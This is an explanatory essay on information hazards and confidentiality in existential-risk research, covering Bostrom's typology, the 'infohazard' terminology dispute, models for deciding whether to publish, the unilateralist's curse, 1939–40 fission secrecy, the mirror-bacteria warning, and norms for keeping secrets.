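# Information hazards and confidentiality in existential-risk research organisations

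## What an information hazard is, and who has to manage one

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term is common in the small field that studies existential risks, which are threats that could drive humanity extinct or permanently ruin its prospects, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems beyond human control. Researchers in that field sometimes discover a danger that others have missed, and they have to decide whom to tell. They also receive confidential information from colleagues, grant applicants and AI companies. Promising to keep it secret creates separate problems, even when disclosure could harm only the person or organisation it belongs to.

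The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues the ways knowledge can do damage. It covers only true information. A false rumour that a safe medicine causes cancer can hurt many people, but that kind of harm is obvious without a new concept. The definition also requires only a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, as the existential-risk research group Convergence Analysis (2020) pointed out. The group also wanted a lower limit, without which the term would apply to all of biology. It prefers "potential information hazard" when someone has no specific reason to expect harm and merely thinks the possibility worth bearing in mind.

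Bostrom's paper does not argue for secrecy, since it doesn't say how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, and he warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. One of his categories, the norm hazard, is the risk that information will upset the shared expectations on which a good social norm depends. Truthful reporting is one such norm, and Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to it is that it is fragile and convenient exceptions would erode it.

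### How the information travels

Bostrom first sorts hazards by the form in which information passes from one person to another. He names six forms, and a bakery with one famous cake can illustrate all of them.

The written recipe, with its quantities and oven times, is a data hazard for the bakery because anyone who copies it can bake the cake. If a rival learns only that the cake contains no flour, that is an idea hazard, because a competent baker can work out the rest. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb, where showing that it was possible gave others a reason to try. If the recipe has sat for years in a cookbook that nobody opens, a newspaper columnist who mentions the page number creates an attention hazard without revealing anything new.

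The remaining forms have less to do with the recipe. A template hazard arises when a competitor watches how the bakery organises its mornings and copies the routine. A signalling hazard arises when customers see the baker buying bread at the shop across the road and infer something about the baker. A customer's vivid account of a mouse on the counter is an evocation hazard, because it may put people off their food when the same fact in an inspector's report would not.

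Signalling matters for anyone who studies human extinction. Bostrom observes that able researchers may avoid subjects that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, and society then neglects the work.

Attention hazards cause existential-risk researchers the most trouble, because the usual defence, that the information was already public, does not address them. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among a huge number of possible methods, and a defender who publishes a careful ranking of society's worst weaknesses shortens that search. Bostrom allows that thinking about existential risk could do more harm than good, though he says one likes to believe that on balance it helps.

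Secrecy can also draw attention to what is being hidden. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, the script of an educational video (Liu and Writer, 2025), describes the case of the Smyth report, the American government's general account of how it built the atomic bomb. Between the first and second public editions in 1945, the Americans deleted a few sentences about an effect that had nearly stopped their reactors from working. Soviet researchers noticed the deletion and concluded that the effect was important.

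Biosecurity researchers now apply Bostrom's term to their own papers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI chatbots help untrained people with biology tasks done on a computer, describes its own publication as a potential attention hazard because it shows that chatbots can lift people with little training to expert level or above. The researchers left out any operational detail but published the result, arguing that concealment would have hidden a fast-changing risk from the people who need to govern it. Leaving out the detail deals with the data hazard but does much less about the attention hazard, since a would-be attacker can learn from the headline result alone that the chatbot is worth trying. The case for publishing therefore has to rest on what defenders gain.

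### What kind of harm follows

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects, in a long list that ranges from spoilt film endings to the end of civilisation. Only a few of the entries are relevant here.

An enemy hazard is the risk that information will strengthen an actual or potential enemy. A country's own research can create this risk. If it invents a weapon that others steal or copy, it may face that weapon in the next war. Bostrom suggests that a country with a comfortable lead might sometimes do better to slow its research, since secrets may leak faster as the lead grows. Companies face a milder version, the intellectual property hazard, in which a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge and weakens its position without wishing it harm.

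A development hazard can arise whether or not a rivalry already exists. Progress in a field gives people new powers, and some of them will cause accidents or abuse what they have learned. Bostrom's example is the basic physics that preceded the atomic bomb, much of it done by people who had become physicists for the joy of discovery. He admits that the line between development hazards and enemy hazards is vague. A researcher who discovers a new way to train AI may worry both that it could help a feared competitor and that it could help everybody build dangerous systems sooner.

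People inside an organisation can also face a knowing-too-much hazard, which arises when possessing information makes someone a target. After Stalin's wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials blamed appendicitis, and the Soviet authorities later executed two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate. The stakes in a research institute are usually far lower, but each person who learns a secret still becomes another possible target for questioning, hacking or pressure.

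An embarrassment hazard is the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts come out. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates, which found that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts, and that the quality of debate seemed to fall. That finding supports ordinary confidentiality among colleagues, even when there is no risk of catastrophe.

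Throughout his typology, Bostrom treats harm as harm to somebody in particular. When the police learn where a burglar is hiding, that information is a hazard to the burglar but not to the public. This point has caused much confusion about the short form of his term.

### The dispute over "infohazard"

"Infohazard" began as an abbreviation of "information hazard". On LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, the tag page *Information Hazards* applies the word to any true information that could harm people if known. Bostrom used the term for the risk, but the forum now uses it for the information itself. The page's two examples are a formula for cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm to people. Someone who learns the formula might welcome it, and the danger is to everyone else, whereas the distressing idea harms the person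 who learns it.

Liu and Writer take their names for the two kinds from Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Sandberg calls the kind that by its nature harms the person who knows it a direct information hazard, and the kind that lets someone harm others an external one. Direct hazards are fairly rare in life but common in fiction, such as Monty Python's joke that makes anyone who hears it die laughing.

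In July 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of one of the field's oldest institutes, asked people to stop using "infohazard" for knowledge that is dangerous to society. He wanted to keep the word for information that a person would ask not to hear. The genetic sequence of smallpox does nothing to a reader's mind, but Yudkowsky would still prefer that nobody had it. He also disliked the slightly mystical air the word had picked up from its other use. He eventually named knowledge that endangers society an "exfohazard".

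Convergence Analysis had taken the opposite side two years earlier. It considered it a misuse to apply "information hazard" only to harm to the knower, because Bostrom's definition also covers harm to others, and those are the cases most worth worrying about. Convergence Analysis is plainly right about the term's history, but Yudkowsky's proposal has a practical advantage. Keeping a direct hazard from someone is a favour they can usually decline, whereas keeping an external hazard from them is a restriction imposed for the sake of others. Using one term for both lets a person who is hiding something discreditable present the restriction as a kindness.

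Usage remains divided. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's objection, the AI company Conjecture published an internal "infohazard" policy with its own, narrower definition. Alignment researchers often use the word for an idea that could speed up AI, and *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) uses it that way. Some people, including Liu and Writer, use "exfohazard". A commenter in the forum discussion *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* recommends it as a quicker way to say "information that should not be leaked". Official writing has kept the long form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence by an international group of experts, uses "information hazards" in the collective sense.

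### Who has to manage them

AI alignment institutes study how to keep the aims and behaviour of very capable AI systems acceptable to humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, is one, and Conjecture, a London company, does similar work. Their insights into how to make an AI system safe may also show how to make it more powerful. Even *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, a polemic against secrecy among such researchers, accepts secrecy about a wholly new technique that would speed up training a hundredfold.

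For biosecurity groups such as SecureBio, which work to prevent pandemics, including deliberate ones, the problem starts before publication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who test whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons risk breaking national security laws or international treaties just by running the study. They often measure something harmless instead, such as how much an AI system helps people culture low-risk bacteria, but this leaves real uncertainty about how large the danger is.

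Funders rarely make discoveries of this sort, but they do receive confidential information. A foundation that pays for existential-risk research reads unpublished plans, asks referees for frank opinions of applicants, and may know that an institute is running out of money before its staff do.

Independent evaluators test AI systems that they did not build. The best documented is METR, a nonprofit. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists access to unreleased models, relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding among the things it guards. In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic also named SecureBio among its evaluators, so one organisation can belong to two of these categories.

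Safety teams inside the AI companies often know more than any of these outsiders, and their employers have their own reasons to keep information private. Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training.

### Three kinds of guarded information

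Between them, these organisations guard three kinds of information. Hazardous findings are facts or ideas that could help someone harm the public. Confidences are things a person or outside body has shared privately, such as a colleague's illness or a referee's low opinion of an applicant. Commercial secrets are valuable to a company because its competitors lack them. Bostrom's definition covers all three, since disclosing any of them could harm somebody, but people in existential-risk work generally use "information hazard" to mean the first. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, likewise treats information hazards and commercial confidentiality as separate constraints on openness, and proposes a special procedure for judging claims that information is hazardous.

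In practice, confidential information and hazardous information differ in who can lift the restriction. A referee who gave an opinion in confidence can agree to let the applicant see it, and a company can publish its own trade secret. No one has that authority over a hazardous finding, because neither the researcher who made it nor their employer can consent on behalf of the people it endangers. METR sorts its information into levels by sensitivity, so staff know how carefully to handle each item. They would still need to know why an item is sensitive to work out whose permission would release it.

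Sometimes the reasons for withholding information overlap. In autumn 2026 METR examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, under an agreement that let the company remove non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

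Suppose one of the removed items described a way of using AI to run experiments faster. It would be a commercial secret, because rivals who copied it would catch up with Anthropic. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast to control would also call it hazardous, because the whole field would speed up. Anthropic could publish a method that was only a commercial secret and lose just its own advantage, but its permission would not make a hazardous method safe to publish, and it would have reason to keep such a method from friendly laboratories as well as competitors. The stated aim fits both reasons for removing the item equally well, so a reader of METR's account cannot tell from it whether Anthropic was protecting its business, the public or both.

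## Deciding whether to withhold information

Researchers who find something hazardous have to compare the consequences of releasing it with those of keeping it private. Release helps defenders prepare and lets other researchers build on the finding, but it also makes harmful use more likely. The net value of release is these benefits minus the added chance of harmful use multiplied by the harm that use would do. Because only the added chance counts, publishing a method today that an attacker would have worked out next week anyway causes one extra week of danger.

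Most information never needs this calculation. Nonlinear, an organisation that starts projects meant to improve the long-term future, published notes that pass on a quick way to sort cases. Researchers first ask how large an effect the information could have, and if the effect is small they can stop worrying. If it is large, they ask how many other people already know the information or soon will. When many people do, controlling what people do with the knowledge, for instance by outlawing a weapon, makes more sense than hiding it. Researchers need to think seriously about secrecy only when the information could have a large effect and few people know it or soon will.

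### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an institute discovers a flaw in a safety system that many countries rely on, and nobody knows how to repair it. An attack through the flaw would kill 1,000 people. Once attackers know about the flaw, there is a 1% chance each year that one of them succeeds, which means an average of ten deaths a year. Publication would also teach engineers something about safety systems in general, which would prevent three accidental deaths a year. The institute considers the next ten years.

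| Who else would find the flaw | Lives saved by publishing now | Lives lost by publishing now | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody for ten years | 30 | 100 | −70 |
| Attackers in six months, who tell nobody | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| Other researchers in six months, who publish | 1.5 | 5 | −3.5 |

The institute should keep quiet if nobody else is likely to find the flaw for ten years. If attackers will find it by themselves within six months, it should publish, because publication gives them only a short head start, while engineers gain knowledge they would otherwise have lacked for the whole decade. The two options break even if attackers would take three years to find the flaw.

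In the last row, other researchers are about to publish, so the institute's silence delays both the benefit and the harm by six months. Both are reduced in the same proportion, so the net value of publishing is still negative, but closer to zero. "The attackers will soon have it" is therefore a much better reason to publish than "someone else will soon publish it", though people often treat the two as the same argument.

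Estimates of how soon others will find something are usually guesses. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for people new to the field, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) warn that ideas can be slow to emerge even when they look obvious afterwards. Darwin thought of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace did. Bakerlee and Alexanian also point out that speaking first doesn't stop a less responsible person from speaking later.

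Their example is an imaginary weapon design that accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over the next thirty years and that others will rediscover in ten. Releasing it now would lengthen the world's exposure by half, from twenty years to thirty. This could raise the total risk by 2.5% (half of 5%), not by 2.5 percentage points as they say, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would become 10.25%. Even this smaller increase means many expected deaths from one disclosure.

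### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The flaw in the hypothetical example could not be fixed. If engineers could fix it everywhere within three months, publication would cause about 2.5 deaths before the danger ended, and the institute should publish even if nobody else was close to finding the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that fields differ greatly in how readily such flaws can be fixed, and that researchers make mistakes when they adopt another field's publication habits.

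Openness is easiest to justify in software. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix reaches users automatically, and flaws are common enough that attackers would probably have found any given one anyway. Openness is harder to justify for physical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths accused the researcher of acting irresponsibly. The case for openness is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

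Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers' ability. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have made it themselves. The zone depends on what researchers publish. An original insight mainly helps capable groups that had come close to it, whereas finished code helps people who could never have written it.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about the risks of publishing AI research after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, in 2019. Critics of the delay argued, as people in computer security often do, that openness helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are on average harder to fix than software, although they expected some remedy to exist in many cases. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive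 by phone, and people can't easily stop treating a familiar voice as evidence of who is speaking. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. The models they had in mind were much weaker than today's, so their conclusion is dated, but it still matters whether a defence exists and can spread easily.

They also reject part of the accounting in the table. They would have each researcher ignore the chance that others will soon publish and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, an institute in the situation in the last row could easily let the prestige of being first outweigh 3.5 lives, and if every institute reasoned that way, together they would bring about the early release that each took for granted. Their rule is persuasive where researchers could agree to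 hold back, but less so for a lone institute that knows its rivals will publish whatever it does, since its silence would achieve almost nothing.

In biology, the decision to withhold information depends heavily on who the likely attackers are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) observe in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, researchers can share easily discovered information quite freely, because those attackers probably have it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an easy insight may help them past a step they couldn't have managed alone. When a dangerous project needs several pieces of knowledge, the missing piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to publish.

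In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a virus they had engineered to control mice killed even vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone might do the same with smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think the worst outcome was a threat to civilisation, so the usual argument for raising the alarm had to be stronger.

In 2013 another team announced what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not stop, and withheld its genetic sequence. At worst, publishing the sequence could have led to a terrorist weapon with limited reach, while withholding it restricted the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins failed, so the secrecy had prolonged a false alarm. Lewis and colleagues still advise that uncertainty about a hazard is usually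 a reason for caution, but they add that information that resolves the uncertainty is very valuable, and secrecy can prevent people from getting it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Often several groups hold the same information, and any one of them can make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such groups release information too often, even if all of them are well-meaning and unbiased.

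In their model, each group estimates the value of release with some random error, and releases if its estimate is above zero. Suppose release is truly bad, by an amount equal to one standard deviation of that error. A group releases by mistake only if it errs on the optimistic side by more than one standard deviation, which happens with probability 0.16 when errors follow the usual bell curve. With *N* independent groups, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

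1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

The probability that at least one group releases the information is about 0.5 with four groups and 0.82 with ten. Adding groups does not make the average group's judgement worse, but the most optimistic group decides whether the information is released.

Real groups are not independent. Ten laboratories that read the same papers and ask the same advisers tend to make the same mistakes, and in the extreme case they behave like one group with a 0.16 chance of error. So 0.82 is an upper limit for ten groups of this kind. The curse also does not apply when only one group has the information.

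Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The groups can pool their evidence, although doing so may itself disclose the information they are deciding whether to release. A group that can't consult the others can allow for the curse in its own judgement, much as a careful bidder at an auction bids below their estimate because the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated most. The group supposes that all the others have decided against release, since only then does its own decision matter, and considers what that implies about whether to release the information.

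In their version of the model where good and bad releases are equally common, four groups do best if each acts only when its estimate of the release's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. For the bad release described earlier, this threshold cuts the chance of a mistake from about 50% to 9%. It rarely blocks a release that is as beneficial as that one is harmful, since at least one of the four groups will still act 94% of the time.

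Groups can also keep their own opinions but act according to a law, a professional custom or a vote. If five groups faced the same bad release, a majority would wrongly vote for it about 3% of the time, whereas if each acted alone, the chance that at least one would release it is 58%. If a vote is impossible, a group can estimate how the others would vote and follow the expected result. Biologists similarly deferred to a collective decision in 1974, when they paused work on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in California could agree on guidelines.

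Deference could suppress warnings people need. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others, and that the imagined vote could include the public as well as officials. They also concede that other pressures to conform may already be too strong, in which case more deference would make matters worse.

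Allowing outsiders to vote would justify Ellsberg's leak, but it makes the rule much less definite, because the answer then depends on whom the leaker imagines voting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, makes the more useful objection that the curse isn't a flaw of collective action in general, since agents who know they are fallible can adjust for it. That gives each group a reason to demand stronger evidence before releasing something, without requiring it to obey the majority. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, complains that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

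The same mathematics applies when any one person can block a release, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. Suppose an organisation lets any of five reviewers veto a warning, and the warning's true value is above zero by one standard deviation of the reviewers' error. Each reviewer wrongly objects with probability 0.16, so the organisation suppresses the warning 58% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent leaves the decision to the most fearful person, just as free release leaves it to the most optimistic one. An organisation that adds reviewers to protect itself from the curse can therefore end up suppressing information it should release.

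### Attention, and suppression that backfires

The comparison still matters for information already in print, because of attention hazards. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Bakerlee and Alexanian use this as a warning to people who run discussion groups. The officials had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to the weapons by showing their fear, without revealing a method.

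Trying to hide information can draw attention to it, which is known as the Streisand effect. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. It's hard to say how common the effect is, because successful suppression leaves nothing to observe, so the famous failures can't show that suppression usually fails. According to one of the posts that Nonlinear summarised, most accounts repeat about ten examples, and "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator".

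The timing of a decision to withhold information appears to matter. In 2011 a Dutch virologist told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a dangerous bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. An American advisory board then recommended against publishing this work and a similar study, and months of international argument followed. Lewis and colleagues argue that such a public quarrel draws attention to the information, shows hostile readers which approaches experts fear most, and can reward scientists who want notoriety. They would rather have institutions judge the hazard before the experiment, when there is no result to leak and the researchers can still choose a different project.

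The bird flu case was also difficult because withholding the work would have hindered a deliberate attacker but would have made it harder to guard against a natural pandemic. Scientists who track wild flu viruses wanted to know which genetic changes to watch for, in case the virus acquired them naturally.

### Options between secrecy and publication

An institute can choose when to release information, how much of it to release, and who receives it, so it has options between telling everyone and telling no one. Each of these choices affects a different part of the comparison.

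Delaying publication helps most when defenders can use the time. Computer security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw first and publish after the company has had time to fix it. If nothing is fixed, delay only postpones the harm, unless the organisation expects better defences later. An organisation can also withhold results by default, as MIRI began doing in 2018, and release them only when someone decides to.

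Partial release is meant to give defenders what they need while helping attackers as little as possible. AI researchers can describe a result but withhold the code or the trained model. After OpenAI partially released GPT-2, two master's students soon replicated it and published their version, partly to prove that the restriction was futile. Their work showed that capable people could get past the restriction, but Shevlane and Dafoe would add that it provided little evidence about whether less capable people could. In biology, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* recommends that anyone who finds a gap in the screening of DNA orders should take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard when demonstrating it. A working demonstration would persuade more people that the gap exists, but it would also teach them more about how to exploit it.

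When only a few people are able to build a defence, telling just those people can capture most of the benefit of disclosure. But each recipient is another person who could release the information, which worsens the unilateralist's curse. Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage even small, trusted groups from thinking up new threats, because vetting people is hard and some vetted people have proved seriously untrustworthy. They do accept careful disclosure to people who could develop countermeasures. Selective disclosure therefore makes sense when each recipient has a definite job to do, but much less sense when the institute only wants to share its worry.

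### Fission research, 1939 to 1940

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Physicists in several countries immediately wondered whether the split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, since such a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled Nazi Germany, feared that German scientists would build one first. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, suggesting that they might hold back their results. Szilard also pressed Enrico Fermi, who was working on the problem at Columbia University and disliked secrecy, to do the same.

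In March Joliot-Curie's team published evidence that fission released neutrons. When Szilard's allies proposed a wider agreement, the French replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. The New York physicists then published as well. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and within days two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about a possible new explosive.

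This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one team's refusal was enough to defeat everyone else's restraint. The French decision was still understandable, because several laboratories were within weeks of the same result and one laboratory's silence would have delayed it very little. Szilard's plan could work only if the whole field followed it, but he was trying to establish it after the race had begun and had no way of reaching everybody. Bostrom and colleagues describe how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, made the same discovery in 1939 and independently decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out and confided in colleagues in Britain.

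The war made restraint easier to organise. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. By then Fermi had agreed, under pressure from Szilard and others, to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite themselves, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much the lack of Fermi's result contributed to that decision. If it did, a few physicists achieved a great deal by withholding a single measurement that their rivals could have used but had failed to obtain themselves.

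Stopping publication also drew attention to the research, because a complete stop in a busy field is hard to disguise. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

The physicists also shared some information with selected recipients. In August 1939 Szilard helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of a German bomb. The United States eventually built the weapon itself. Bakerlee and Alexanian think it plausible that the scientists who raised the alarm sped up the nuclear arms race. Rotblat later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat. The decision to tell friendly governments may have had a larger effect than the attempt to keep results from Germany,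 which gets most of the attention.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. The scientists thought the ability to make one was at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody try.

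The case for telling the public depended on who was likely to build mirror life. Some of the article's authors had wanted to make it. According to the technical report that accompanied the article, well-intentioned scientists would probably have continued towards it if nobody had raised concerns. They most needed the warning, because they could not avoid a danger they hadn't heard of. A malicious group could do little with the warning in the near term, because success within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, such groups were far below the Goldilocks zone.

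The idea was not secret either, since scientists had first warned about mirror organisms in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). The authors added a thorough analysis and a great deal of publicity, so the main risk was an attention hazard. They also took more care over the unilateralist's curse than most people who publish. Most had begun as sceptics, and James Smith, who helped to coordinate the group, told the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that leading immunologists and ecologists had looked for flaws in the argument and found none that removed the risk.

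Scientists responded quickly. Smith said in 2025 that everyone who had previously said they wanted to create mirror life was now calling for nobody to do it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the co-authors do not believe anyone is still actively pursuing mirror bacteria. This is their impression of their field, not an audit, but they know most of the people involved.

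Publication also let other scientists disagree. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks scientists are still far from being able to make mirror organisms. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an April 2026 article, reports that Zhu and others consider it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research, which could have medical benefits.

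If Perrin is right, the warning has held back some useful research and prevented a smaller danger than Adamala and colleagues feared. The loss to research should be modest, since they asked for no new restrictions on making ordinary mirror molecules for medicine. The current debate is mostly about the steps between making those molecules and making a whole mirror cell, such as whether to build certain complex parts of the cell. If the group had kept its analysis private, Perrin and Zhu could not have challenged it, and any error might have lasted as long as the mistaken claim about botulinum toxin.

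Governments have moved more slowly than scientists. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders as a first step towards regulation. The United Nations' scientific advisory board said in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged American policymakers to start early on laws and treaties because these take so long. Yet in July 2026 *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that few people outside specialist circles had heard of the subject and that governments had not yet set out policies. The scientists who issued the warning had expected to have at least a decade to act, of which more than a year had passed.

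A reader of the forum post announcing *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* mentioned a benefit of publication that is easy to leave out of the comparison. Biosecurity had seemed to outsiders to rest on secret fears they could not check, the reader said, and now everyone could discuss at least one extreme danger in reasonable detail. That may make it easier to argue for general defences without revealing other hazards.

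Any harm from the warning would take longer to appear. Smith now worries most about malicious people who might want to make mirror bacteria in the long term, and some of them may first have heard of the idea through the warning. Smith argues for pausing the riskiest research because scientists can resume it later but can't undo knowledge once it is out. The warning can't be taken back either if it attracts a malicious reader.

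## What people mean when they ask for secrecy

An institute that shares a secret with selected people depends on them to keep it, but the usual request, "please keep this between us", doesn't say what they should do. One listener takes it as a lifelong promise and another as advice not to post the news online. Raymond Arnold, who works at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, wrote about this problem in *Can you keep this confidential?* in 2020, under the name Raemon. Arnold's social circle is close to the funders of existential-risk work, so a casual remark about a friend can affect whether the friend gets a grant. He wants people to discuss what they mean by secrecy before anyone shares a secret.

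### The terms of a secret

Arnold would first find out whether the secret matters much. When he gave a talk on secrecy, an audience member said that asking for it was mostly a social nicety, and Arnold agreed that people usually want only ordinary discretion. If the news then does more damage than the person who shared it expected, that person remembers a promise and judges the person they told by a standard that neither of them had mentioned.

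Arnold describes ordinary discretion using a term from epidemiology. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects, and an outbreak dies out if the number stays below one. By default, he offers to try a little to keep a secret's reproduction number below one. He tells anyone who wants more than that, "you are asking me a favor".

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this offer is worth. If each person who hears a secret tells *R* others on average, and *R* is below one, the expected number of people who end up knowing it, including the first listener, is

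1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

That makes two people when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. When *R* is 1.1, the number grows without limit, reaching about 19 after ten rounds of retelling. Limiting the story to ten people works well if the speaker only wants to keep it off the internet, but poorly if one particular funder must not hear it, because existential-risk research is a small field and that funder may well be among the ten.

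Someone who needs more than discretion can ask for a promise. Arnold doesn't make promises by default, because other people would be right to trust him less if he broke one. He also worries about groups in which everyone casually promises secrecy. Most members will have broken a promise at some point, so anyone with a grudge can choose whom to punish for it. He instead offers to make an honest effort and says openly that this is less than a promise, though someone who has just let slip something painful may take that as indifference.

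The two people also need to agree on who must not find out, and how much those people may guess. The strictest agreement requires the listener to give away nothing that would let anybody infer the secret, even by a change of expression. Arnold thinks this is too much to expect of most people. A looser agreement lets the listener say "I can't talk about that". Even looser agreements let the listener talk freely as long as the news doesn't reach one named person, or describe the problem without identifying anyone. The difference matters most when the existence of the secret is also secret. For example, a director who says "I can't discuss the merger" reveals that there is a merger, even though its terms stay confidential.

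A secret is more of a burden the longer it must be kept. Ben Pace, who took part in the discussion after Arnold's talk, was much more likely to agree to keep a secret for three months than for four years or forever. Secrets without an end date accumulate, and another participant pointed out that someone keeping a hundred small ones has to check every sentence against all of them before speaking.

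People also disagree about whether the listener may have a confidant. Arnold finds it a burden to have nobody who can help him think a situation through, and he almost always wants one for serious secrets. One of his readers tells friends that anything they say may reach a future partner unless they object. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, goes further in a guideline for its staff, *Two can keep a secret if one is dead*. If an outsider wants an employee to keep a secret, the employee should ask to share it with at least one colleague. If the outsider refuses, the employee may still accept, but should treat the secret as a burden.

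### Owning information and handling it with care

People who have agreed on all these terms can still misunderstand each other, because they may want secrecy for different reasons. Arnold describes two.

The first meaning is ownership. Someone who shares their social security number or their private feelings about a colleague still considers the information theirs and wants the listener to use it only in ways they approve of. If Alice tells Bob something about herself, Bob may tell Carol only if he is confident that Alice would agree and Carol accepts the same terms.

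The second meaning is caution. A physicist who works out how to build a nuclear reactor may feel no ownership of the idea and be glad to teach it, but will want to know whether a listener would misuse it or pass it to someone who would. Caution can also apply to harmless facts that mislead when someone repeats only half of them. Suppose Bob insults Alice while they are improvising a scene, and Carla overhears. She does no harm by telling Dave the whole story, but Bob suffers if Dave repeats only the insult.

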